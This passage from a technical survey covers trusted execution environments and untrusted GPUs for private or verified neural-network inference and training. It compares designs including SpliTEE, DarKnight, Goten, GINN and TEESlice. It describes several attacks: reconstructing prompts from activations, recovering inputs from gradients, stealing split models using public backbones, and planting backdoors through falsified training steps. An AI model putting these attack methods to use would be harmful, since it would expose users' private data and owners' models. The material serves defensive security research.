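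Chen and colleagues tested four language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on a TDX machine. The table shows VeriAttn's speedup for the complete models.

| Test | Compared with a *Slalom*-style split | Compared with the TEE alone |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token, 6,000-token prompt | 2.60 to 3.38 | 3.14 to 5.19 |
| Time per token, 10,000-token answer | 3.86 to 5.42 | 2.21 to 3.15 |

In prefill, the simple split was faster overall than the TEE alone because it speeds up the projections. But it was slower than the TEE for attention by itself. At 6,000 tokens, VeriAttn computed attention 4.19 to 4.62 times as fast as the split and 3.05 to 3.49 times as fast as the TEE. In a test of 100 generated tokens, all four models chose the same tokens with the checks as with standard attention.

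Adding privacy to VeriAttn would be difficult. Its speed depends on the GPU running several steps in a row, including a non-linear one, before the enclave intervenes. A mask on the queries would pass through the exponential, so the enclave could no longer subtract it. Chen and colleagues leave this problem to future research.

### Keeping attention in the enclave

*SpliTEE* protects the prompt and keeps attention in the TEE, so it never has to mask a product of two secrets. It offloads all the projections except the last one in each feed-forward step. In timing tests with prompts of about 100 tokens and answers of up to 800, the operations left in the TEE had little effect on the total time. For a prompt of several thousand tokens, the TEE's share of the total time would be much larger.

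An attack in the evaluation shows why the projections' inputs need masks. The service provider records the unmasked inputs the GPU receives in the first layer for about 2,000 public texts, and trains a copy of Llama-3.2-3B to turn such inputs back into text. On 500 new prompts, the reconstructions scored 80% on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning and recovered about 72% of the original tokens. When GPT-5.4 cleaned up the wording, the similarity score rose to almost 90%.

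The provider could even read the prompt exactly, without training anything. The first layer's input is each token's entry in the model's embedding table after a simple normalization. The provider has that table, so it could normalize every entry and look for the one that matches each input.

*SpliTEE*'s floating-point masks are random noise from a normal distribution, and a smaller privacy parameter ε means more noise. With ε = 1, deciding which of two tokens lies behind one masked input is at least as hard as deciding from a single draw whether a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has a mean of 0 or 1. The best possible guess about the mean is right 69% of the time.

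Since rounding errors grow with the noise, ε also affects accuracy. The table compares the answers in *SpliTEE*'s 100-prompt test with those of the unmodified Llama-3.2-3B.

| Setting | Identical answers | Matching tokens | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ε = 1 | 84% | 91.5% | 99.7% |
| ε = 1/√*n* for a prompt of *n* tokens (about 0.08) | 10% | 42.6% | 95.6% |
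| Adapted *Slalom* | 0% | 20.2% | 93.1% |

With ε = 1, the reconstruction attack failed, even when the attacker had trained on inputs with the same kind of noise. Similarity fell to about 5%, and the reconstructed text shared no more tokens with the prompt than two unrelated prompts share.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than ε = 1, because that figure covers only one masked input. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers, and each sends the GPU at least three different inputs for every token. Under *SpliTEE*'s rule for combining them, 84 inputs with ε = 1 give an overall ε of √84, or about 9.2. At that level, the best possible guess between two tokens could be right more than 99.99% of the time. *SpliTEE* acknowledges that a full account would include every offloaded operation and every generated token, but says this would require an overwhelming amount of noise.

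The real risk is probably lower than this calculation implies, because *SpliTEE* bases the noise on a worst-case difference between tokens that real text may never approach. The failed attack adds only limited reassurance, because it recovered less than three-quarters of the tokens even from unmasked inputs, where a table lookup would have found them all. A better attack might still succeed on masked inputs. *Slalom*'s uniform masks do not have this weakness.

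*SpliTEE* gains accuracy and some speed in return. It was nearly twice as fast as TDX alone and at most 43% faster than the adapted *Slalom*, which has to convert numbers to integers and back for every projection. For 400-token answers, the two differed by about 2 seconds. Neither version checked the GPU's results, and *SpliTEE* would need a check that tolerates rounding.

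## Training with gradients computed on untrusted GPUs

Training on an untrusted GPU also requires multiplying two secrets together in every linear layer, rather than only in attention. The weights change after every batch, so the enclave cannot keep using values it computed from the old ones. Designers have either split the work among several GPUs that must not pool their data, or given up privacy and only checked the results.

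### Three products per layer

Training adjusts a network's weights in many small steps. Each step runs a batch of examples through the network and computes a loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are. It then works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would change if each weight or intermediate value changed slightly. For a linear layer with inputs *x*, weights *W* and outputs *y*, let δ be the gradient with respect to *y*. Each training step needs three matrix products for this layer.

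| Product | Formula | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | *y* = *xW* | Goes on to the next layer |
| Input gradient | δ*W*ᵀ | Goes back to the previous layer |
| Weight gradient | *G* = *x*ᵀδ | Corrects the weights |

Each takes the same number of multiplications, so a training step takes about three times as much arithmetic as inference on the same examples. The new weights are *W* − η*G*, where η is a small number called the learning rate.

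In the earlier example, *x* was (3, 5) and *W* had the rows (2, 1) and (4, 3). Suppose δ is (1, −2). The input gradient is (1·2 − 2·1, 1·4 − 2·3), or (0, −2), and the weight gradient has the rows (3, −6) and (5, −10). With a learning rate of 0.1, the updated *W* has the rows (1.7, 1.6) and (3.5, 4).

The weight gradient is the hardest product to protect because both of its factors, *x* and δ, depend on the private training data. Masking both leaves the same cross terms as masking queries and keys in attention.

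The other two products involve *W*, which has just changed. For the mask (60, 77), the unblinding factor was (428, 291) before taking remainders, but with the new weights it should be (371.5, 404). The value *Ws* that the enclave stores for Freivalds' check is also out of date.

Changing weights are less of a problem for checking than for masking. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training with very large batches, so that one new *Ws* can be used for many examples. For 512 examples and a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the check then takes about 21 million multiplications, compared with 8.6 billion for the product. *GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020) gives such a check for each of the three products. A large batch does not help with masking, because every example needs its own mask.

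Tramèr and Boneh left private training as an open problem and listed two further obstacles. The first is that weights vary widely in size during training, so a fixed conversion to integers no longer works. Gradients are also often tiny, and *Slalom*'s rounding would turn a gradient of 0.0001 into zero. The second obstacle is that the GPU can read the weights, which a customer training on private data may want to keep secret.

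### *DarKnight*: mixing several inputs with noise

*DarKnight*, by Hanieh Hashemi, Yongqin Wang and Murali Annavaram of the University of Southern California, needs no precomputed masks. The enclave takes *K* inputs and a random noise vector *r* and mixes them in *K* + 1 different ways:

*x̄ⱼ* = α₁ⱼ*x*₁ + … + α_*K*ⱼ*x_K* + α₍*K*₊₁₎ⱼ*r*.

The coefficients α are random and secret, and each mixture goes to a different GPU. GPU *j* multiplies its mixture by *W*. Because the layer is linear, the results are mixtures of *x*₁*W*, …, *x_KW* and *rW* with the same coefficients. This gives the enclave *K* + 1 equations in *K* + 1 unknowns, which it solves. One unknown is *rW*, the old unblinding factor, which the enclave now gets from the GPUs and discards.

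The weight gradient needs another idea, since each input has its own δ. Hashemi and colleagues point out that training needs only the sum over the batch, *x*₁ᵀδ₁ + … + *x_K*ᵀδ_*K*. Each GPU still has its mixture from the forward pass. It combines the gradients with public coefficients β and computes

*Eⱼ* = *x̄ⱼ*ᵀ(βⱼ₁δ₁ + … + βⱼ_*K*δ_*K*).

The enclave multiplies each result by a secret number γⱼ and adds up the products. It chooses the coefficients so that, for every *i* and *k*, the sum of γⱼα_*k*ⱼβⱼᵢ over all the GPUs is 1 if *k* = *i* and 0 otherwise. The total then includes each input multiplied by its own gradient exactly once, while the noise and the products of inputs with other inputs' gradients cancel.

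A small example modulo 101 uses single numbers in place of vectors. The inputs are 3 and 4, the noise is 60, the weight is 2, the gradients are 5 and 2, and every γ is 1.

| GPU | Mixture | Times the weight | Gradient combination | Mixture times gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *x*₁ + 2*x*₂ + *r* = 71 | 41 | δ₂ = 2 | 41 |
| 2 | 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *r* = 70 | 39 | δ₁ = 5 | 47 |
| 3 | *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *r* = 67 | 33 | −δ₁ − δ₂ = −7 | 36 |

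For the forward pass, the enclave computes 39 − 33 = 6 and 41 − 33 = 8, the two inputs times the weight. For the weight gradient, it adds 41, 47 and 36 to get 124, which reduces modulo 101 to 23, or 3·5 + 4·2.

### How many GPUs may collude

A single mixture is as safe as a masked input in *Slalom*, because *r* is uniformly random modulo a prime (here 2²⁵ − 39). But two GPUs that compare their mixtures can remove the noise. In the example, GPUs 1 and 3 could subtract 67 from 71 and get the second input, 4. In practice the coefficients are secret, but that gives little protection. Many numbers are zero after the non-linear step, and wherever all the inputs are zero, each mixture is just a multiple of the noise. The ratio between the two mixtures is the same at all those positions, so the GPUs can find it and use it to cancel the noise everywhere else, leaving only a combination of the inputs.

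*DarKnight* can tolerate *M* colluding GPUs by using *M* noise vectors. That takes *K* + *M* GPUs, plus one more for checking the results, so the limit for *K*′ GPUs is

*K* + *M* + 1 ≤ *K*′.

With eight GPUs and four inputs at a time, up to three GPUs can collude without exposing the inputs. The proof relies on the noise coefficients having full rank, which is not quite enough, because two GPUs could still receive mixtures with identical noise and remove it by subtracting one mixture from the other. The enclave must ensure that every set of *M* columns of the coefficients is linearly independent, as random columns almost always are.

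An extra GPU receives one more mixture, which gives the enclave more equations than unknowns. The enclave solves for the results in two ways and rejects them if they differ. Errors would go unnoticed only if several GPUs made errors that cancel under coefficients hidden from them.

The scheme depends on the GPUs having separate owners, or at least on an intruder controlling only some of them. Hashemi and colleagues suggest renting GPUs in different regions or from different cloud companies. A single untrusted operator, the main threat in most of these designs, would see every mixture. The first version of *DarKnight* used floating-point numbers and Gaussian noise, and sent all the mixtures to one GPU. It claimed a leak of less than one bit per megapixel image, but that GPU could have cancelled the noise in the way just described. *Privacy and Integrity Preserving Training Using Trusted Hardware*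 (2021), a workshop version, introduced several GPUs but kept floating-point numbers. The final version moved to arithmetic modulo a prime.

### What the gradients give away

The proof covers the mixtures, but the GPUs also receive the unmasked δ for every example and the updated weights after every batch. Hashemi and colleagues argue that δ contains no sensitive input data. They acknowledge that weight gradients can leak information, but treat this leakage as outside the scope of their work and expect large batches to remove nearly all of it.

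That expectation is too optimistic for fully connected layers, because the GPU knows each δ separately. Suppose a batch contains the inputs (3, 5) and (4, 9), with gradients (1, −2) and (3, 1). The summed weight gradient has the rows (15, −2) and (32, −1). If *a* and *b* are the first numbers of the two inputs, the first row gives the equations

*a* + 3*b* = 15 and −2*a* + *b* = −2.

The solution is *a* = 3 and *b* = 4. The second row gives 5 and 9 in the same way, so the GPU has recovered both inputs exactly. A VGG16 layer with 4,096 outputs gives 4,096 equations per row, far more than the GPU needs to separate a batch of 128 images if their gradients are linearly independent. The attack works without collusion, but it recovers the layer's inputs rather than the photographs themselves. It is harder for convolutions because their weight gradients also add up over all positions in the image.

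The last layer reveals the labels directly. With the usual loss for classifiers, δ is negative only for the correct class.

### *DarKnight*'s speed in training and inference

Hashemi and colleagues timed training on ImageNet with an SGX processor and three Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti GPUs, mixing two images at a time. The enclave prepared the next images while the GPUs worked. The table's speedups over SGX alone come from dividing one published ratio by another.

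| Network | Speedup over SGX alone | Three unprotected GPUs compared with *DarKnight* |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 11.4 | 24 times as fast |
| ResNet50 | 5.3 | 41 times as fast |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.9 | 28 times as fast |

The average speedup is 6.5x. Without the overlap, non-linear operations in the enclave took 50% of the time for VGG16, communication 26%, mixing and decoding 19%, and the GPUs' arithmetic 4%. For ResNet50, non-linear operations took 75%, mostly because its normalization layers, which rescale values using averages over the batch, have to stay in the enclave.

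The same mixing works for inference. It lets the enclave skip *Slalom*'s offline phase but requires one extra GPU computation for every *K* inputs. With four images at a time, VGG16 ran 15 times as fast as in SGX alone and about 30% faster than with *Slalom*'s masks. With integrity checks and three images at a time, it was about 13 times as fast as SGX and 1.45 times as fast as *Slalom*. The comparison favors *Slalom* because it leaves out the offline phase, but *Slalom* needs only one GPU, and it doesn't matter who controls it. Mixing more than four images made inference slower because the images no longer fitted in the enclave's memory.

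### *Goten*: hiding the weights as well

*Goten* (Ng, Chow and colleagues, 2021) hides the inputs, gradients and weights. It uses three servers, each with a GPU, and two of the servers also have an enclave. The method assumes that no two servers collude, so Ng and colleagues suggest that competing cloud companies or well-known institutions operate them.

The protocol adapts Beaver's method for multiplying two secrets, *a* and *b*, which can be any pair of matrices in the training step. Both enclaves know *a* and *b*, and they share the seeds for all the random numbers.

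1. The third server's GPU generates two random masks, *u* and *v*, and sends the enclaves their product *uv*.
2. The enclaves compute *e* = *a* − *u* and *f* = *b* − *v*. They also split *a* into random shares *a*₀ + *a*₁, and *b* into *b*₀ + *b*₁.
3. The first GPU receives *a*₀, *b*₀, *e* and *f* and returns *a*₀*f* + *eb*₀.
4. The second GPU receives *a*₁, *b*₁, *e* and *f* and returns *a*₁*f* + *eb*₁ − *ef*.
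5. The enclaves add both answers to *uv*, and the sum is *ab*.

Suppose the secrets are 3 and 5, the masks are 20 and 30, and all arithmetic is modulo 101. The third server multiplies the masks and returns 600, which reduces to 95. Subtracting the masks from the secrets gives the differences *e* = 84 and *f* = 76. If the first secret is split into shares 40 and 64, and the second into 10 and 96, the other two GPUs return 42 and 80. The three results add up to 217, which reduces to 15, the product of the secrets.

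The third GPU does the multiplication that an enclave would otherwise do in advance, so fresh masks never run out. But it holds *u*, so together with either of the other GPUs it could compute *a* = *e* + *u*. The first two could also recover *a* by adding their shares. Ng and colleagues also assume that the GPUs follow the protocol. In a version with two servers, the enclaves prepare *uv* themselves, which roughly doubles the running time.

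*Goten* handles the changing range of values with an earlier method called SWALP. The enclave keeps the weights in floating point. Before multiplying two matrices, it finds the largest absolute value in each, scales each matrix by a power of two to fit 8-bit integers, and randomly rounds the entries up or down. If the largest gradient is 0.003, the scale is 2¹⁵, so 0.003 becomes 98.3 and 0.0001 becomes 3.3. The enclave rounds 3.3 up to 4 with probability 30% and down to 3 otherwise, so the errors average out over many steps.

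Ng and colleagues used *Goten* to train VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. *Goten* processed 196,733 images an hour, 6.84 times as many as their SGX-only system. It was 133 times as fast as Falcon, a cryptographic system with three servers, although Falcon's figure is for a somewhat larger network. *Goten* reached 85% accuracy 10.8 times as fast as the SGX-only system and 89% accuracy 4.9 times as fast. The SGX-only system reached 90% within 200 passes over the data, but *Goten* did not. On images of breast tissue, *Goten* reached 86% accuracy in 47 minutes.

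Ng and colleagues combined measurements from different machines to get these times. They measured the enclave's work on a desktop computer because the cloud machines with GPUs could run SGX only in a simulation mode without protection. They also calculated that the servers need a connection of at least 100 megabits a second for *Goten* to beat SGX alone.

*AsymML* (Niu, Ali and Avestimehr, 2021) divides the data between the enclave and the GPU instead of relying on separate servers. A matrix of inputs is often close to a low-rank matrix, which is the product *PQ* of a tall, narrow matrix and a short, wide one. The enclave needs little computation to multiply this low-rank part by the weights *W* if it computes *QW* first and then *P*(*QW*). The GPU multiplies the remainder by the weights. Most of the recognisable content stays in the enclave, but the remainder is not uniformly random, so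 how much it reveals depends on the data.

### Checking a random sample of steps

*GINN* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2022) protects only integrity. It is meant for models such as traffic-sign detectors, whose training images may be public but whose errors can be fatal. The attacker wants to plant a backdoor that makes the trained model assign images containing a certain pattern to a class the attacker chose, but work normally on other images.

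The GPU receives the training data unmasked and computes the gradients. The enclave picks the examples for each batch, updates the weights and saves a record of the steps it selects for checking. It repeats those steps later, while the GPU continues training, and uses Freivalds' algorithm to check the large matrix products. If any checked step is wrong, the enclave does not sign the finished model.

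If the enclave checks each step with probability *p* and the attacker falsifies *n* steps, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Share of steps checked | 1 false step | 10 false steps | 70 false steps | 280 false steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 51% | 94% |
| 3% | 3% | 26% | 88% | 99.98% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99.94% | Over 99.99% |

If 70 of a million training steps are false, the enclave must check about a tenth of all the steps to have a 99.9% chance of catching at least one false step. But a single false step would usually go undetected, and if its size were unlimited, it could replace the whole model. The enclave therefore clips the gradients, limiting every value to a narrow range, so that an attacker needs many false steps to plant a backdoor.

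The number of false steps an attack needs is found by experiment. When Asvadishirehjini and colleagues retrained the last five layers of a 34-layer ResNet on ten ImageNet classes, their attack needed 280 false steps with loose clipping and 2,540 with very tight clipping. The tight clipping also lowered the attacked model's accuracy on ordinary images from 71% to 57%. On CIFAR-10, clipping made little difference to the final accuracy of honestly trained models. These step counts come from particular attacks, and a cleverer attacker might need fewer.

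Checking a tenth of the steps with Freivalds' algorithm made training VGG networks about 22 times as fast as recomputing every step in SGX. The algorithm itself contributed a factor of 2.2 to that speedup, but only 1.2 for ResNets. The enclave may still fall behind the GPU. For the 34-layer ResNet, the GPU processed about 60 images a second and the enclave could check 1.8, so the enclave could keep up only if it checked at most 3% of the steps.

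### From image classifiers to language models

The networks in these experiments are small by current standards. The largest network that Hashemi and colleagues timed on ImageNet's 1.2 million images was VGG16, and they measured accuracy only on CIFAR-10. Ng and colleagues trained VGG-11 on small images. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues timed networks up to the size of VGG19 on ImageNet, but trained complete models only on smaller datasets. Llama-3-8B has nearly 60 times as many weights as VGG16. Its attention layers also multiply one secret matrix by another, which *DarKnight*'s mixing cannot handle even in the forward pass.

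Data transfer alone would rule out private pretraining on this scale. In the forward pass, Llama-3-8B's projections send roughly 10 MB per token across the boundary. Chen and colleagues' measurements imply a rate of 10 GB/s between a confidential VM and its GPU. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take about 30 years over one link, before counting the backward pass. Fine-tuning an existing model on 10 million tokens would need under three hours of transfers, which is tolerable if someone solves the problem of attention.

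Checking the GPUs' work without also providing privacy scales better, because the main transfer is one gradient value per weight, regardless of the number of tokens in the batch. For eight billion weights, that is 32 GB per step, which takes about three seconds to transfer. However, the enclave would still have to repeat whole training steps that normally occupy many GPUs.

Wang and Annavaram, two of *DarKnight*'s three designers, later worked on GPUs that have their own TEEs (*Fastrack*; Wang, Rajat and colleagues, 2024).

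## Keeping only the sensitive layers in the enclave

When a company ships its model to a customer's device, the simplest way to keep the weights secret is to run a few chosen layers in the enclave and the rest unprotected on the GPU. This needs no masks, and data may need to cross the enclave boundary only once per input instead of at every layer. But it works only if the exposed layers are of little use without the hidden ones.

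Any customer can send queries and study the answers, which researchers call black-box access. A customer who can read the weights has white-box access and can copy the model. Splitting the model is meant to leave the customer no better off than someone who sees only its predicted labels.

### Choosing what to hide

*DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) hides a network's last layers by running them in Arm's TrustZone, which had only 16 MiB of protected memory on the test board, and leaves the earlier layers in ordinary memory. It is mainly meant to defend against membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a particular record, such as a patient's scan, was in the training data. Networks partly memorize their training examples, and earlier research had found that the first layers learn general features such as colours, while the last layers learn details specific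 to the task.

To test this, Mo and colleagues trained an attack model on the network's activations (the intermediate values each layer passes on), gradients and loss. They measured the attack's precision, meaning the share of the records it labelled as training data that really were training data. For AlexNet, an image classifier trained on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, hiding only the output layer reduced precision from 84.7% to 51.1%, about as good as guessing. For a 110-layer ResNet, precision fell from 88.3% to 50.6%. Hiding the first layers instead made little difference. Protecting the last layer added about 3% to the CPU time for inference.

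Other designs choose individual weights. Jiahui Hou and colleagues (2022) hide the weights with the largest absolute values, because a network's accuracy collapses if even a few of these are wrong. Later researchers call this scheme Magnitude. *NNSplitter* (2023) changes a small set of weights so that the exposed model performs badly, and keeps the information needed to correct them in the enclave. It picks these weights with an optimization procedure, because an attacker could more easily find them if they were the ones with the largest gradients. It also keeps the altered values within the normal range so that they do not stand out.

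*SecureInfer* assigns operations to the enclave by type. The enclave runs a language model's query, key and value projections, attention, feed-forward matrices and LoRA adapters, which are pairs of small matrices that fine-tuning adds to a model while leaving the original weights fixed. The abstract also places non-linear layers in the enclave, but the paper's table of components puts the activation functions on the GPU.

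*SecureInfer*'s security test does not show whether this choice works. A smaller model trained on the answers to 1,000 queries matched 83% of the original's tokens without any defence and 56% with the defence. *SecureInfer* also adds noise to its outputs, which probably explains the drop, because someone who only sends queries gets the same answers wherever the layers run. The test did not include an attacker who reads the GPU's memory.

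### Filling the gaps with a public model

These choices all depend on the attacker having no similar model to substitute for the missing part, an assumption their designers rarely stated. But many companies fine-tune a public pretrained model on their own data, and the attacker can download the same model.

In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) tested what such an attacker could do. They reviewed 15 papers, sorted the ten that fitted their setting into five groups, and attacked one design from each. The attack has four steps.

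1. Work out the network's architecture and download a public model with the same or an equivalent one.
2. Copy the exposed weights into the public model, leaving its own weights wherever the enclave hides the originals.
3. Send queries to the protected model and record the labels it returns. The number of queries is less than 1% of the size of the training set.
4. Train the patched model on those labels.

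For CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images, this means fewer than 500 queries, or five per class. That is enough because the attacker is missing few weights. An 18-layer ResNet has about 11 million weights, but with ten classes its last layer has only 5,120 (512 × 10). An attacker who has all the other layers needs to relearn only those 5,120.

The table gives the results for an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. A guess about membership would be right 50% of the time.

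| What the enclave hides | Accuracy of the stolen copy | Accuracy of membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.6% | 82.8% |
| Last layer (DarkneTZ) | 70.1% | 81.1% |
| First four layers (Serdab) | 78.0% | 82.9% |
| Largest 1% of weights (Magnitude) | 74.8% | 67.6% |
| A random 20% of layers, with the rest scaled (Soter) | 79.3% | 76.3% |
| Non-linear layers, with the rest disguised (ShadowNet) | 78.5% | 83.7% |
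| The whole network | 15.4% | 50.0% |

In Zhang and colleagues' main results, which cover three networks and four datasets, the stolen copies were on average 3.8 to 4.3 times as accurate as a copy made with black-box access. With no protection, they were 4.3 times as accurate.

Hiding the last layer defeated membership inference in Mo and colleagues' test but barely reduced it in Zhang and colleagues' test. Mo and colleagues' attacker analysed only the visible layers and did not try to rebuild the hidden one. Zhang and colleagues' attacker first built a working copy of the whole network, then used the copy's confidence scores to judge whether an image had been in the training data.

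The schemes did not fail in every case. *TEESlice*, an extended version of the study, added two networks, bringing the total to 20 combinations. When Magnitude protected a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the stolen copy was right only 14.3% of the time, close to the black-box figure of 12.1%. But when the same network was trained on CIFAR-100, the copy's accuracy was 74.7%, against 17.2% for black-box access.

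Zhang and colleagues did not attack *NNSplitter*, but *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* points out a general weakness of changing only a small number of weights. Each column of the weight matrix keeps largely the same direction, so it remains similar to the corresponding column in the public model. Replacing 1% of a column's entries with unrelated values of typical size leaves a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the original, where 1 means the same direction. An attacker can use the public model to identify which entries look wrong.

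Zhang and colleagues attacked only models that had started from public ones. A model trained from scratch, with no similar public model available, would probably be harder to steal if the enclave hid a large block of layers. Hiding only the last layer would still offer little protection, because the attacker would have few weights to learn.

### How much of the network has to be hidden

Hiding more of the network makes it harder to steal but slower to run. Zhang and colleagues therefore increased the hidden part step by step until their attacks did no better than against a fully hidden model. They measured the hidden part's size as a share of the network's arithmetic and averaged the results over the 12 combinations.

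| Part hidden | Share needed to stop theft | Share needed to stop membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| Last layers | 82% | 17% |
| First layers | 95% | 68% |
| Largest weights | 91% | 56% |
| Random intermediate layers | 95% | 42% |

In 35 of the 48 tests of model theft, the enclave had to run the entire network, which removes the reason for splitting it. The membership results partly support Mo and colleagues, since hiding the last layers required less computation in the enclave, on average, than the other defences. But hiding one layer was not enough, and for the 18-layer ResNet the enclave had to do 24% of the arithmetic.

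The share of arithmetic that had to run in the enclave was also hard to predict. Protecting AlexNet from theft by hiding its last layers meant running 100% there when the network was trained on CIFAR-10, but 39% when it was trained on STL-10, another set of photographs. A company would have to attack each of its own models to find a safe setting, and a better attack could later make that setting unsafe.

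Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to training a model on private data before dividing it. Training adjusts weights throughout the network, so the layers placed outside the enclave contain private information too.

### Separating the private part before training

The paper's own design, TEESlice, separates the sensitive layers from the rest before training on the private data instead of after. It starts with a public pretrained network, the backbone, and never changes its weights. It trains only small additional layers, called slices, on the private data. Each slice takes the output of one backbone layer and adds to the input of a later one. The enclave runs the slices, and the GPU receives only the public backbone weights.

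To keep the enclave's work small, the owner starts with many slices, each 18 times smaller than the corresponding backbone layer. Training also sets a scaling factor for each slice's output. The owner removes the slices with the smallest scaling factors, retrains the rest, and repeats this as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's.

The slices still need protection from an attacker who watches their inputs and outputs. Suppose the enclave hides a linear layer with the rows (2, 1) and (4, 3), and the attacker sees it turn (3, 5) into (26, 18) and (1, 2) into (10, 7). If *a* and *b* are the weights in the first column, then

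3*a* + 5*b* = 26 and *a* + 2*b* = 10,

so *a* = 2 and *b* = 4. The second column follows in the same way. A layer with 512 inputs would take 512 independent observations. TEESlice therefore keeps the backbone's non-linear functions in the enclave too, and uses *Slalom*'s masks and Freivalds' check for everything it sends to the GPU.

With TEESlice, stolen copies were on average 1.23 times as accurate as black-box copies, and membership inference was no better than guessing. When Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 30,000 queries, they found no significant difference between TEESlice and a fully hidden model.

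On average, the slices needed 4.95% as much arithmetic as the original network. On a desktop computer with an SGX processor and an Nvidia GTX 1080, TEESlice ran on average 18 times as fast as the original network did in the enclave. Part of that gain comes from using a different network, because the backbone was always an 18-layer ResNet, even when the original was the much larger VGG16. The speedup was 27 to 47 times for VGG16, but only 6 to 8.5 times when the original was also an 18-layer ResNet. The slices took 40% of the running time, data transfer 36%, non-linear functions 21% and the GPU's work 3%.

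These timings don't include preparing the masks. The owner can compute the unblinding factors on its own servers instead of in the customer's enclave, but then the device has to download new ones for every input.

Zhang and colleagues report an average relative accuracy loss of 0.34%, excluding AlexNet, whose accuracy mostly improved because the backbone was a better network. Some losses were larger; on CIFAR-100, the 18-layer ResNet's accuracy fell from 79.9% to 76.8%. An earlier design, eNNclave, also used a public backbone but put only the last layer in the enclave. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, its accuracy fell by an average of 34%, which suggests that private training has to include more than the last layer.

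For transformers, *TEESlice* uses LoRA adapters as the slices. In tests on vision transformers, which classify images, the remaining adapters took about 0.1% of the arithmetic, not counting the enclave's other work, such as the non-linear functions. There was almost no loss of accuracy. Masking is inefficient for attention, so *TEESlice* proposes replacing some attention layers with a version that multiplies only by fixed weights. This version is less accurate, so training determines which layers can use it.

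TEESlice's main limitation is that it needs a suitable public backbone. The method fits a company that adapts an open model to its own data. A company that has trained a model from scratch has no public part to give the GPU, since all its weights are private. It could build slices around someone else's open model, but it would be protecting a different and possibly weaker model. Even with a backbone, a task very different from those the public model was trained on might need much larger slices.

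### Why unmasked activations expose the input

In the cloud, where the user's input is the secret, hiding the last layers does not help because the input enters through the exposed first layers. A designer could instead hide the first layers and send their output to the GPU. Mo and colleagues note that early activations reveal the most about the input, while the last layers reveal the most about membership in the training data. A single cut therefore cannot protect both while keeping only a few layers in the enclave.

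Serdab runs the first layers in the enclave until the activations no longer resemble the original image. Shredder adds noise trained to remove information about the input without spoiling the prediction. *TEESlice*'s survey found no formal privacy guarantee for any design with a single cut, partly because it is hard to define how much a long list of activations reveals. Tests can show only that a particular reconstruction attack failed.

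Even if nobody could reconstruct the image, the activations would still contain everything the remaining layers need. A provider that runs those layers can therefore read the prediction, such as the diagnosis for a medical scan. Moving the last layers into the enclave would not prevent this if the provider owns the model, because it could run its own copy. With language models, the activations can also reveal the input. *SpliTEE*'s attacker recovered about 72% of a prompt's tokens from unmasked activations.

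## Disguising the weights given to the accelerator

TEESlice needs a public model that can be exposed to the GPU. A company that wants to deploy its own network unchanged can instead disguise all the large weight matrices before giving them to the GPU. The GPU multiplies by the disguised weights, and the enclave, which holds the secret transformation, corrects each result. *MirageNet* (2026), a recent design of this type, describes disguising weights as the prevailing way to protect models on users' devices. Researchers have broken most published disguises, because the structure that lets the enclave undo them quickly also leaves patterns in the weights.

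### Shuffling, scaling and low-rank masks

A disguise is useful only if the enclave can undo it with far less work than multiplying by *W*. That rules out a fully random mask on the weights, so designers use more structured transformations.

A permutation Π puts the columns of *W* in a secret order. Scaling multiplies each column by its own secret number, which is the same as multiplying *W* by a matrix *D* with those numbers on its diagonal. A low-rank mask adds a product *AB*ᵀ, where *A* and *B* have only a few columns each. The mask changes every weight, but the enclave can remove its effect with little computation by computing the short list *xA* and then (*xA*)*B*ᵀ.

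In the earlier example, *W* had the rows (2, 1) and (4, 3), and the input (3, 5) gave (26, 18). The table shows three disguises for this layer. The scaling numbers are 3 and 2. The mask uses *A* = (1, 2) and *B* = (5, 7), so it adds the rows (5, 7) and (10, 14).

| Disguise | Formula | Rows the GPU receives | GPU's answer | Enclave's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | *W*Π | (1, 2) and (3, 4) | (18, 26) | Swap the two numbers |
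| Scaling | *WD* | (6, 2) and (12, 6) | (78, 36) | Divide by 3 and by 2 |
| Low-rank mask | *W* + *AB*ᵀ | (7, 8) and (14, 17) | (91, 109) | Compute 3·1 + 5·2 = 13, then subtract 13·(5, 7) = (65, 91) |

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs takes 16.8 million multiplications. Undoing a permutation takes none, undoing the scaling takes 4,096, and removing a rank-one mask takes 8,192.

An attacker who saw enough of a layer's inputs and corrected outputs could solve for *W*, as with TEESlice's slices. The enclave therefore has to hide some intermediate values too, usually with one-time masks, and this brings back the work of preparing unblinding factors.

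### Six published designs

ShadowNet was designed for convolutional networks, TSQP for quantized ones, and TransLinkGuard and LoRO (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, *LoRO*, 2025) for transformers. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compares most of these disguises and adds a new one, ArrowCloak.

| Design | Weights the GPU receives | Goal | Enclave's work on linear layers |
|---|---|---|---|
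| ShadowNet | Shuffled and scaled channels, plus a mask | Secrecy | Masks the input, removes both masks' effects, reorders and rescales |
| Soter | *W* times one secret number, which changes periodically | Secrecy and integrity | Divides by that number; checks test inputs; runs some layers itself |
| TransLinkGuard | Rows or columns in a secret order | Secrecy | Masks and reorders the input of one matrix per layer, then removes the mask's effect |
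| TSQP | Substitute weights trained to look different, divided by a secret scale | Secrecy and integrity | Multiplies by the scale; checks test inputs |
| LoRO | *W* + *AB*ᵀ | Secrecy | Subtracts (*xA*)*B*ᵀ |
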